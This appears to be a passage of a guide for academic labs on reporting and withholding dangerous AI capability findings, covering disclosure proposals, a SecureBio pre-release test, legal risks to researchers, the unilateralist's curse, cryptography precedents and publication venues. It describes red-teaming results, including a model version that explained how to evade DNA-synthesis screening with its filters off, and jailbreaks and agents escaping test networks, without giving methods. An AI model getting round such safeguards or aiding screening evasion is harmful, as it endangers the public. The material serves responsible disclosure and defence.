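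*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach, covering flaws in general-purpose AI that include safety and security problems as well as dangerous capabilities. It recommends a standard report form with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes at every major developer with legal protection for people who use them, and a coordination centre that can send one report to all the affected organisations. The centre would help when many models share the same jailbreak or capability.

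The two proposals fit together fairly well. A university could use Longpre and colleagues' form to warn a developer, while O'Brien and colleagues' office would bring in agencies that can act outside the AI industry. But the broad definition of a flaw could delay the handling of a report about a pathogen if a coordination centre also receives thousands of complaints about biased or false answers.

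Governments and companies have adopted only pieces of this. Some developers pay for reports about safeguards. Gold Eagle resembles the proposed office in structure but handles software flaws. In January 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that required companies to report some test results to the government. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of NIST slides from a May workshop, distinguishes the ongoing exchange of safety information from formal incident reports to an authority. A hazardous capability that hasn't hurt anyone fits the first category better, but the new state laws mostly deal with the second. No US office is responsible for receiving such findings from whoever makes them.

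### A report that led to a change before release

Reporting can move quickly when the recipient is expecting it, as it did when SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October 2026, and SecureBio sent preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions of the model on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's public release, and published a summary, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on 2 December.

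The main problem was how the model responded to requests for help getting dangerous DNA past suppliers' screening. OpenAI normally relies on both the model's own refusals and a separate filter. With the biological filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. Sometimes the new model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still explained how to evade screening, which could help someone who had a dangerous sequence.

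After SecureBio's interim report, OpenAI provided a version that refused 100% of the requests with the filters off. The report led OpenAI to repair a second layer of protection, which would matter if someone got past the filter or if OpenAI disabled it for a trusted customer. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the repair didn't close a route that had been open to the public.

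The capability remained. A version without biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the screening-evasion test, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8%. SecureBio had reported a weak safeguard, which OpenAI could strengthen in a week. Removing the capability would probably have taken much longer.

SecureBio also had advantages that most academics lack. It had arranged access with OpenAI in advance, received versions that the public couldn't use, and had someone at the company waiting for its results. A university lab that finds the same problem through an ordinary account can't switch off the filter to see how the model behaves without it, and its email may go to a general support queue.

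### What can happen to the researcher?

Researchers who report a dangerous capability may have broken the developer's terms to find it. Many AI companies forbid users to bypass safeguards, so a jailbreak that exposes a real danger can still get an account suspended. A suspension could stop the lab from checking whether the company has fixed the problem, and could interrupt the work of any other groups that share the account.

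Lawsuits against good-faith researchers are less common, but the threat of one can keep a student quiet. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and it includes no explicit exception for research. Testing an agent on the lab's own isolated machines isn't unauthorised access, but the case is much harder if the agent escapes onto someone else's network. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover tests for dangerous biological capabilities.

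Some attempts to confirm a finding could themselves be crimes. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of making a controlled substance to test a model's recipe. They also warn that a model might derive classified nuclear information, and the law on researchers who receive it that way is unsettled. A lab that suspects either problem should stop and call the university's lawyers before reporting the details to anyone else.

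To reduce these risks, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in 2024, asking AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. They suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, so that companies wouldn't have to judge every applicant. The proposal protects only people who follow the rules, and a company could still act against someone who caused harm, which addresses companies' reasonable worry that attackers would claim to be researchers.

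US law has no general safe harbour for AI research. Some companies offer their own, but these are often limited to security flaws or to an approved bounty programme. Terms that cover a login flaw may not cover a jailbreak that produces a virus protocol, so a lab should check them and save a copy on the day it starts testing.

A separate US law protects organisations that share information about cyber threats from some lawsuits. It could help a lab that reports a software vulnerability, but it probably doesn't cover a finding that a model is good at biology. Its protections were also due to expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renewed them, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Industry groups wanted an extension to 2035.

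Whistleblower laws address a different threat, retaliation by the researcher's own employer. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff at frontier developers, so it rarely helps an academic. A more useful federal law protects employees of organisations with federal grants who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to certain people, including members of Congress, an agency's inspector general, the officials who oversee the grant and university managers who investigate misconduct. The list doesn't include journalists or AI companies. A postdoc whose professor wants to suppress a finding therefore has better protection when telling the grant agency than when telling the model's developer. Students who aren't employees may have no protection.

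### What should the first report contain?

The first message should help the recipient decide how urgent the problem is without helping anyone who intercepts it. O'Brien and colleagues would include the model's identity, the tests and their results, the safeguards in place and a label showing how sensitive the information is. They would leave out the model's architecture, training data, training techniques and fine-tuning methods, mainly to protect trade secrets. In a university lab, the fine-tuning method may also be the most dangerous part of the finding.

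The table adapts their list to an academic lab. No official form exists, so splitting the report into stages is an inference from the containment guidance.

| Stage | Include | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| First message, by email or web form | Contact details, model and version, broad type of harm, whether the weights are public, urgency, and a request for a named person and a secure channel | Prompts, outputs, sequences, code and methods |
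| Main report, by secure channel | The specific claim, comparison with other tools, test conditions, number of successes and attempts, remaining doubts, who else knows, and what the recipient should do | Full transcripts, working protocols and modified weights |
| Follow-up, if the recipient can't reproduce the result | The fewest examples that show the problem, using a harmless substitute where possible | Anything the recipient doesn't need for a fix |

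In its first message about a cyber finding, the lab might say that a named model can break into a common type of server without human help, and that it did so in nine of 20 attempts on the lab's own network. The lab shouldn't name the weakness or attach the agent. Reporting the failures as well as the successes helps the recipient judge the result, and makes the lab more credible if it has to report something else later.

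The lab should assume that people other than the recipient may read the message. Members of the public can request a US agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, and a public university's emails may fall under a similar state law. Exemptions exist, but leaving a dangerous protocol out of an email is safer than arguing for an exemption later.

The lab should also make a specific request that both sides can check, such as "Please confirm by Friday whether the filter blocks this type of request." If it only writes "Please investigate," the recipient has to decide what counts as enough. If the lab wants to publish, it can propose a date and explain what would make it wait longer, but threatening to release the full method would be hard to justify when a patch may not be possible.

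### What if nobody answers?

Companies fail to reply to reports often enough that the lab should plan for it. O'Brien and colleagues cite the journalist Mark Pesce, who tried to report an AI flaw in 2024 and described understaffed companies and unclear reporting channels. They warn that poor channels can lead people to publish too early.

There is no official timetable for reporting dangerous capabilities. For an urgent problem in a hosted model, the lab could give the company two working days to acknowledge the report, then try someone else there, such as a safety researcher or the legal department. A message from the university's research-security office may get more attention than one from a student. If a week passes without a useful answer, the lab can approach CAISI or the UK institute, or CERT/CC if the problem involves software. It should still leave out the details, contact one body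 at a time where possible, and log each attempt.

A company may also dispute what the lab tells it, replying that other models can do the same thing or that its filter already blocks the request. The lab can check both claims. If it still thinks the company is wrong, it can ask a specialist who works for neither side to look at the evidence. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear way to settle such disputes between developers and the testers they hire, and an outside academic has even less influence than a hired tester.

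When a software company doesn't respond to a report of a flaw, publishing the flaw is often justified, because users can then turn off the affected software or change products. A warning about a hosted AI model can sometimes help too, for example by letting hospitals prepare for a new kind of attack without revealing how the attack works. But if the public can't act on the information, the company's failure to respond doesn't make the details any safer to release.

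## When is it right to hold a finding back?

Once a lab has warned the people who can reduce the danger, it makes sense to withhold a finding from everyone else if publishing it would help attackers more than defenders and the secret will probably last long enough to make a difference. Few findings meet both conditions in full, but many contain a part that does, such as a list of toxic molecules or a working protocol.

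The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) is useful for deciding which part of a finding to hold back. It distinguishes dangerous data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from dangerous ideas, which can do harm without any technical detail. Drawing attention to something already public can also be a hazard. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. If a lab deletes a protocol from its paper but announces in the abstract that its model can make a bird flu virus spread between mammals, it has still published the dangerous idea.

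### The argument for withholding

The argument needs four premises:

1. The finding gives uplift to people who would use it to cause harm.
2. Nobody else would publish it soon.
3. The lab can keep it secret.
4. Secrecy costs defenders less than it costs attackers.

A lab doesn't need to be equally sure of all four conditions for withholding a finding. If the finding doesn't help attackers, or if defenders need it more than attackers do, secrecy does harm from the first day. If another group publishes the same finding next month, secrecy stops working, and the lab has lost a month and perhaps some credit. A leak can be worse than either, because the finding may reach attackers while defenders still know nothing about it.

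To judge uplift, the lab has to ask what a reader would gain from its paper, which may be much less than a user would gain from the model. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) sets out a way to assess whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. For attackers, the factors include whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could understand and apply it. An attacker could not do much with a benchmark score, but could easily apply a fine-tuning recipe that runs on one graphics processor.

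How soon someone else will make the same finding depends mostly on what it required. If a student made it in a few weeks with a public model and public data, others will probably make it within months. Related work was published before the Toronto group's paper on its worm appeared. Others may take much longer to reach a result that required years of unpublished laboratory measurements. Researchers are poor judges of this for their own findings. Pride can mislead them as much as eagerness to publish, by persuading them that nobody else could have done the work.

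Keeping a finding secret gets harder with every person who knows about it. If each person had a 1% chance of revealing it in any given month, the chance of a leak within a year would be about 38% with four people and about 91% with 20. Silence can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in Western journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

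Shevlane and Dafoe examine the fourth premise most closely. They think AI researchers borrowed their attitude to disclosure from computer security, where publication often favours defenders because flaws are easy to patch. AI research may offer no such fix. If a model writes persuasive fraudulent emails, the weakness is in the people who read them, which a software patch can't fix. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that a lab can't assume publication usually favours defenders, though they don't claim that it usually favours attackers.

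### The case for openness, and the replies

Withheld results are more likely to be wrong because few people can check them, whereas any reader of the Toronto paper can redo the calculation behind its headline percentage. If a scoring bug goes unnoticed, defenders may spend money on a danger that doesn't exist.

A lab that holds a finding back can still have it checked, because checking takes only a few competent people and the lab can show the evidence to two outside specialists in confidence. How well this works depends on the claim. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other improved on known attacks against a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. The cryptographer Matthew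 Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can verify the HAWK attack by running the code, which recovers keys in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is a subtler speed-up and is harder to check. Even a computer-checked proof of such a result depends on the theorem being stated properly, and it often takes a human expert to judge that. Claims about biological uplift are harder still to check, because the experts disagree with one another.

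Publishing a finding in full also informs defenders the lab doesn't know about, such as a vaccine group in another country or the only security officer at a small hospital. A public warning that leaves out the method can reach them too, and is often enough. But defenders who don't know how an attack works can't easily test whether they have stopped it.

People may also distrust a lab that withholds a finding, because claiming that a result is too dangerous to show attracts attention and protects the lab from criticism. Critics made this complaint about OpenAI in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. OpenAI released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. An outside reviewer who has nothing to gain can answer much of this complaint by confirming the result.

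A lab that holds a finding back can still protect its claim to credit by publishing a hash of the full manuscript. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a word. When the lab releases the manuscript, anyone can recompute the hash and check it against the published one to confirm that the lab already had the result on that date.

A hash can't replace a publication when a student applies for jobs, though. A professor with 200 papers can easily lose one, but a doctoral student may lose half a thesis and usually has the least say in the decision. In most cases the lab can publish a reduced version, if a journal or conference will take it, and the university can let examiners read the rest in confidence. Where that isn't possible, the university should extend the student's funding. Otherwise its most junior researcher bears the burden of protecting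 everyone else, and the next student who finds something will have a good reason not to mention it. In the US, withholding a result can also bring it under export controls.

Bostrom catalogues the ways true information can do harm, but he also takes seriously the case for almost unlimited openness. On this view, the norm that scientists report what they find is valuable and fragile, and each convenient exception may weaken it. That is a good reason to withhold as little as possible and to say openly when something is missing. The case for printing a protocol for a pandemic virus is weaker, because scientists could leave it out without much danger to the norm.

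### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten labs hold the same dangerous result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 65%. In general, with *n* labs and an error rate of *p*, it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When several labs have found the same hazardous capability, any one of them can make it public, but none can keep it secret alone. Whether it gets out therefore depends on the lab that is most optimistic about publishing. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

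| Labs with the result | Chance that at least one publishes, if each errs 10% of the time | If each errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

One careful lab can do little to reduce this risk. If it cuts its own error rate from 10% to zero, there is still a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will publish. Consulting peers reduces the risk far more, provided that every lab does it. If each lab asked one outside expert who also errs 10% of the time, and published only if the expert agreed, its chance of wrongly publishing would fall to 1%. The chance that at least one of the ten labs would wrongly publish would fall from 65% to about 10%.

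Too many vetoes cause the opposite mistake. If a finding is harmless, and each of ten reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly calling it dangerous, a rule that lets any of them block it will suppress it 65% of the time. A majority vote avoids both problems. Among ten independent voters who are each right nine times out of ten, more than half will be wrong about once in 7,000 cases. But labs rarely know who else has the same result, and finding out means telling people about it, so two or three reviewers chosen for different expertise are more realistic.

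Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that a lab that can't consult anyone should try to do what all the groups able to publish the finding would decide together, even if it disagrees. If several other groups could easily have produced the result and none has published it, they may have thought it too dangerous. But they may also not have looked for it, so their silence is only weak evidence of danger.

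These figures assume that the labs err independently, and they often won't. Ten labs that compare their models with the same outdated public tool may all overlook the same danger. If they always err together, the chance that anyone publishes falls from 65% to 10%. But in that case consulting one another won't help, because a peer will miss whatever the lab missed. A machine-learning group therefore learns more from a virologist or a security specialist than from another machine-learning group.

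If ten labs have the same finding, a rumour that one is about to publish gives the other nine a reason to go first, which makes them all more likely to publish. Labs also differ in how often they err. If nine labs would wrongly publish 1% of the time and the tenth would do so half the time, the chance that at least one publishes is 54%, almost all of it due to the tenth lab.

### How the argument went in cryptography

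Cryptographers had this argument in the 1970s with the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. The NSA was used to being almost alone in studying cryptography. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private individual, warned a professional society that discussing such work at international meetings might break arms-export law. Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend Hellman but worried about his students, so at a conference that autumn he presented their papers while two of the students stood silently beside him.

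The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, then withdrew it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, argued publicly that open research could damage the agency's intelligence work, and asked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended one in which authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes but not insist on them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

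Some researchers took part, but the arrangement had no penalties and faded as the field grew. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the two students from 1977. Merkle by then worked at Xerox, which held the paper back. Someone with a copy gave it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

Withholding a finding can delay public knowledge of it by a few years or by more than a decade, as two cases from the 1970s show. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, at the British agency GCHQ, devised essentially the encryption method that three MIT researchers published as RSA in 1977. GCHQ didn't acknowledge his discovery until 1997. In 1974 IBM's designers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique for attacking ciphers, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics didn't publish it until about 1990. IBM had used the knowledge to strengthen DES, the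 US encryption standard of the time, so the public benefited from it without knowing why. But other designers, who hadn't been told, built ciphers that the technique could break.

The DES case also shows how secrecy can lead to distrust. For years, academics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in the part of DES that the secret knowledge had made stronger. They were wrong about that, but the NSA had also favoured a shorter key, which did weaken DES. Decades later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden gave researchers good reason to think that the NSA had put a back door in a different standard.

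Open research in cryptography turned out well for defenders. It produced the methods that now protect online banking and private messages, and the US government relaxed most of its export controls on encryption in 2000. The comparison with AI has limits because the NSA's losses are classified, so outsiders can't weigh them. Cryptography is also unusually well suited to openness because people can replace a broken cipher. The comparison is weaker for biological hazards, since people can't replace the human immune system.

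### December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. According to their joint statement, reported in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In its own press release that day, quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), the NSA called them "a significant threat" when combined with existing concerns about quantum computers. Neither document named the broken method, and outsiders had no way to tell how serious the problem was.

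In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in encryption while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, don't share the weaknesses. In July Anthropic had published its attacks on HAWK and the cut-down AES, neither of which affected a system in use. It withheld its methods this time, when people were relying on the vulnerable encryption.

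The joint statement doesn't mention a pause in research, but journalists reported that the NSA had asked for one. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, Anthropic as early as October. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) is less certain that all three complied. He reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. Reuters's sources say the NSA is also considering security clearances for sensitive research and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be legal requirements or how widely they would apply.

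The secret began to come out within hours of the announcement, when Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the algorithms that the NSA wanted replaced with those it still tolerated. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or badly weakened. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, wasn't convinced, because the NSA had recommended the same alternatives in earlier guidance. By 5 December, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, was asking how strong those curves would be if the rumours were true. None of this revealed a method of attack, but it may have shown other researchers where to look, which is the kind of hazard Bostrom had in mind when he distinguished ideas from data.

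Defenders could start work without the method because the replacement, post-quantum encryption, already existed. On 3 December NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to it, starting with their most critical systems. A lab is unlikely to meet a much stronger case for withholding, because few dangerous findings come with a replacement ready for defenders to use.

Secrecy still had drawbacks. Soghoian (2026), a critic of the NSA's approach, describes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* experts who could explain the problem but, as he understands it, have sworn to keep quiet. He fears that panic will push organisations into rushed upgrades that break important systems. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer. Because the NSA's work includes breaking codes, it has a conflict of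 interest in judging when the public should learn that a code is weak.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research itself. The reported request doesn't separate the two. She argues that cryptography became trustworthy through decades of people trying to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), made the related point in July that this is the best possible time to find out which new encryption standards are weak,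 because the world is choosing them now.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that the government has such a strong interest in encryption that it is right to determine "who sees what when". Soghoian answered in the Reuters story that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

Goldwasser has the better argument, with one qualification. Research produces results that someone can steal, so a lab with poor security has a reason to stop until its security is fixed. That justifies a pause of weeks with a clear condition for restarting. One of Reuters's sources said the reported pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long halt would mostly delay the people trying to find and fix weaknesses before others find them.

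Security clearances would be a particular problem for universities if the NSA extended them to academic research, because many groups would have to exclude the student who made the discovery. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work once the government classified it.

The companies have not said when they will publish their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the middle of 2027, but many other organisations will take longer, and two labs have already found the weaknesses independently. When a university lab in the same position decides to withhold a finding, it should also set a date to reconsider, and bring that date forward if it learns that someone else is close to the same finding.

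## What do journals and conferences require, and can a paper be published in part?

A lab that holds back part of a finding can usually publish the rest. Most venues will consider a paper that omits dangerous details, and *Science* has published one under a formal arrangement for sharing those details with approved researchers. But few venues check carefully for dangerous capabilities, and a paper may already be public by the time anyone reviews it. The lab therefore has to decide what to leave out before it submits.

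### The machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish most of their important papers at conferences rather than in journals. The three largest general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

NeurIPS (2026) tells authors in its handbook to communicate the known or anticipated consequences of their research, for instance in a compulsory checklist. It says they should release a model with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as making users agree to a code of conduct, but a code of conduct wouldn't do much to stop someone who wants a weapon. NeurIPS also refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, but that rule wouldn't exclude a protein model built for designing vaccines. The handbook's reading list on dual use has one entry, the 2022 drug-design paper.

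A paper gets an ethics review mainly when someone flags it during the ordinary review. Ethics reviewers can suggest changes but can't reject the paper, though the program chairs can reject it on ethical grounds in extreme cases. In a call for volunteer ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that such rejections are rare, and that it gave the authors substantial guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. Each volunteer reviews up to five papers, mostly during two weeks in July. NeurIPS doesn't ask for expertise in biology or computer intrusion in the call. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) said that a paper presenting a new attack should include defences, which a lab can't do if none exist.

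ICML requires an impact statement in every paper, but provides a stock sentence for authors who see no consequences that "must be specifically highlighted". Only a lab that hasn't found a hazardous capability can honestly use that sentence, and this includes labs that never looked for one. According to ICML's *Research Ethics* page, authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work, but needn't fully address speculative uses of general-purpose methods.

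For its 2027 conference, ICLR recommends an ethics statement of up to a page when a paper raises concerns such as "potentially harmful insights". Every author must also acknowledge a code of ethics, which ICLR last reviewed in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Under the code, researchers should disclose a system's capabilities and problems to "the appropriate parties", including anyone who may deploy it. That is good advice for a lab with a dangerous finding, but the code includes no instructions for following it.

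The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language technology. Authors submit through ACL Rolling Review, which uses a checklist on ethics, societal impact and reproducibility. One question is whether they discussed potential risks. ACL reserves the right to reject papers on ethical grounds.

These checklists grew out of an experiment in 2020, when NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of broader impact. It dropped the requirement a year later. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected all the 2020 statements and concluded in a 2022 paper that such requirements need better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from companies and universities, recommended that research leaders consider harmful consequences earlier in a project and that conferences review risk separately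 from scientific quality. Conferences have partly adopted separate risk review. Considering harms earlier would have helped more with hazardous capabilities, but conferences can't do much to encourage this because they don't see the work until the end of the project.

### What security researchers do differently

Computer-security conferences have more experience with papers that could help attackers. In 2025 the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the four leading conferences in the field, began requiring an ethics section in every paper. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that the symposium rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because that section was missing. They also interviewed 20 security researchers, several of whom warned that too many rules would encourage researchers merely to comply, for example by having a language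 model write the ethics section.

USENIX has since relaxed the requirement. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 symposium, makes the section "strongly encouraged" but no longer mandatory. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission, and the conference can reject a paper on ethical grounds. The call also refers authors to the 2026 guidelines, in which USENIX says that not publishing finished research is sometimes the most ethical path.

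Of the conferences discussed here, USENIX has the most useful rules for a lab that wants to publish in part. Authors must share their code, data and models or explain why they can't, and "adversarial risk" is an acceptable reason. For 2026, USENIX gave exploits for unpatched flaws as an example of what authors might withhold, but it still expected them to share the rest. Authors can also request an embargo. A paper accepted in the first cycle for 2027 is due in final form on 14 January, and an embargo would keep it off the website until the symposium opens on 11 August, nearly seven months later.

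### Journals and preprint servers

*Nature* and *Science* have had biosecurity procedures since the early 2000s. In 2003 their editors joined others in stating that journals should modify or decline a paper if its potential harm outweighs its benefits. *Nature* asks authors in the life sciences to report dual-use hazards on a form, and its editors can consult security specialists as well as the usual reviewers. *Science* asks authors to identify dual-use research of concern and refers such papers to its editor-in-chief. Both journals developed these procedures mainly for experiments on pathogens, so a lab submitting a paper about a hacking agent should raise the hazard in its cover letter.

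The July 2026 US policy on dangerous pathogen research requires little of journals, saying only that they "should consider" procedures for reviewing potential dangerous gain-of-function research. Authors must describe their precautions, any information controls that their funding requires, and the status of their university's review only if a journal asks them to identify such research in their cover letters. The policy says that research institutions "will avoid public release" of information that compromises national security or the safety and security of life-sciences research, but it doesn't specify who decides which information that covers.

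Most machine-learning researchers post their papers on arXiv, a preprint server whose submission process includes no questions about misuse. Its moderators check mainly that a paper is scholarly and in the right category. bioRxiv, the main server for biology, does screen papers for biosecurity risks, though only in a basic check before posting.

| Venue | Must authors disclose misuse risk? | Who reviews it? | What can the venue do? |
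|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Yes, through a checklist or in the paper | Ethics reviewers, if someone flags the paper | Suggest changes; reject in extreme cases |
| ICML 2026 | Yes, though a stock sentence is often enough | Ethics reviewers, if someone flags the paper | Reject in extreme cases |
| ICLR 2027 | Recommended where relevant | Ordinary reviewers can raise concerns | Refuse the paper at any point |
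| ACL | Asked in a checklist | Ethics reviewers, if someone flags the paper | Ask for changes or reject |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged | All reviewers | Ask for more information, reject, or grant an embargo |
| *Nature* | Yes, in the life sciences | Editors, with outside advice | Edit, delay or reject |
| *Science* | Yes, for dual-use research of concern | The editor-in-chief, with outside advice | Edit, delay or reject |
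| arXiv | No | No dedicated reviewer | Decline or hold a paper under its general rules |

A journal can delay a paper for as long as a repair takes. Most conferences publish on a fixed date, so a paper that isn't safe to publish by then usually has to wait for another conference.

### Why a venue's review comes too late

NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and USENIX let authors post preprints during review. ICML and USENIX also explicitly allow talks. An ethics reviewer may therefore flag a protocol after it and its code have been online for two months. The authors can take it out of the final version, but they can't remove copies other people have made. Authors can withdraw a paper from arXiv, but its earlier versions stay available.

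Submitting a paper can itself make hazardous details public. In 2026, ICML began publishing the original submission of every accepted paper, including supplementary material, next to the final version. If a reviewer persuades the authors to cut a dangerous passage, anyone who compares the two versions can find it and see that somebody thought it was dangerous. ICLR releases all submissions after its decisions, including rejected ones. Papers withdrawn from ICLR after the submission deadline stay in a public section for withdrawn papers, and authors can't delete them, even if they realise the next day that an appendix contains a working protocol.

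The lab should therefore leave out of the first submission anything it wouldn't want published. ICLR lets authors share code through a link that only the reviewers and area chairs can see, but the submission platform could leak. In November 2025, a software flaw in OpenReview, which many of these conferences use, exposed the names of anonymous authors and reviewers.

### Ways to publish part of a paper

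The safest option is usually to report only aggregate results, such as how often a model succeeded across all the tasks. Readers can then judge how capable it is without learning how to use it. The lab still has to be careful about detailed breakdowns, because an attacker could learn from a table of scores by pathogen where the model is most useful.

Withholding particular prompts, sequences or code lets the lab explain more of its reasoning, but only works if readers can't easily reconstruct what was removed. The lab can test this by giving the redacted draft to a trusted specialist who hasn't seen the original and asking how long reconstruction would take. If the specialist would need only a few hours, the redaction offers little protection.

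Delaying the details makes most sense when somebody is working on a fix. The lab can publish a warning now and promise to release the method on a set date or after a specific event, such as a patch becoming available. If no fix is likely, the lab can give the details to a third party that shares them only with people it approves.

Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues at the research organisation RAND have developed a framework and toolkit for making these choices about biological information, because they think institutions lack clear guidance. Labs can divide datasets in similar ways. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the National Academies, describes several levels of access between public data and highly classified data. Iraola Iribarren (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have called for safeguards on high-risk biological datasets. *Science* then published *Biological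 data governance in an age of AI* (2026), which proposes restricting only a narrow set of pathogen data and reassessing the restrictions regularly. That seems sensible, since most biological data pose little risk and many researchers need them.

### The 2025 *Science* paper

An earlier attempt to share withheld details with approved scientists failed. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to omit the full methods from two papers on H5N1 influenza, one of them by Ron Fouchier's group. Officials struggled to find a legal and practical way to give the methods to the people who needed them. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board changed its advice, and both papers later appeared in full.

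Microsoft's researchers had a better plan for *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), which found that software for screening DNA orders could miss some AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins. The project grew out of a case study they were writing in late 2023 for a biosecurity workshop. A small group at the workshop recognised the problem as a "zero-day", the security term for a flaw that has no fix yet. The researchers then brought in DNA-synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, an account by Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer and the paper's senior author.

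The partners worked in confidence for ten months on tests and patches, more than three times the 90 days Project Zero usually allows for a software flaw. The paper appeared on 2 October 2025, about two years after the project began. Horvitz says the researchers waited until the protections were "in place and widely adopted". He describes the patches as "adopted globally", but AAAS, which publishes *Science*, reported that three of the four screening tools tested had adopted them. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes DNA synthesis as a key choke point because it turns a digital design into something physical.

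The researchers also had to decide what to publish. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce the work, while others wanted to limit the risk of misuse. The researchers settled on tiers of data and code, ranging from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. IBBIS, the Geneva nonprofit that works on DNA screening, controls access in three steps:

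1. A researcher applies with their identity, affiliation and intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts checks that the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. An approved researcher signs a usage agreement, including a promise not to disclose the material, and then receives it.

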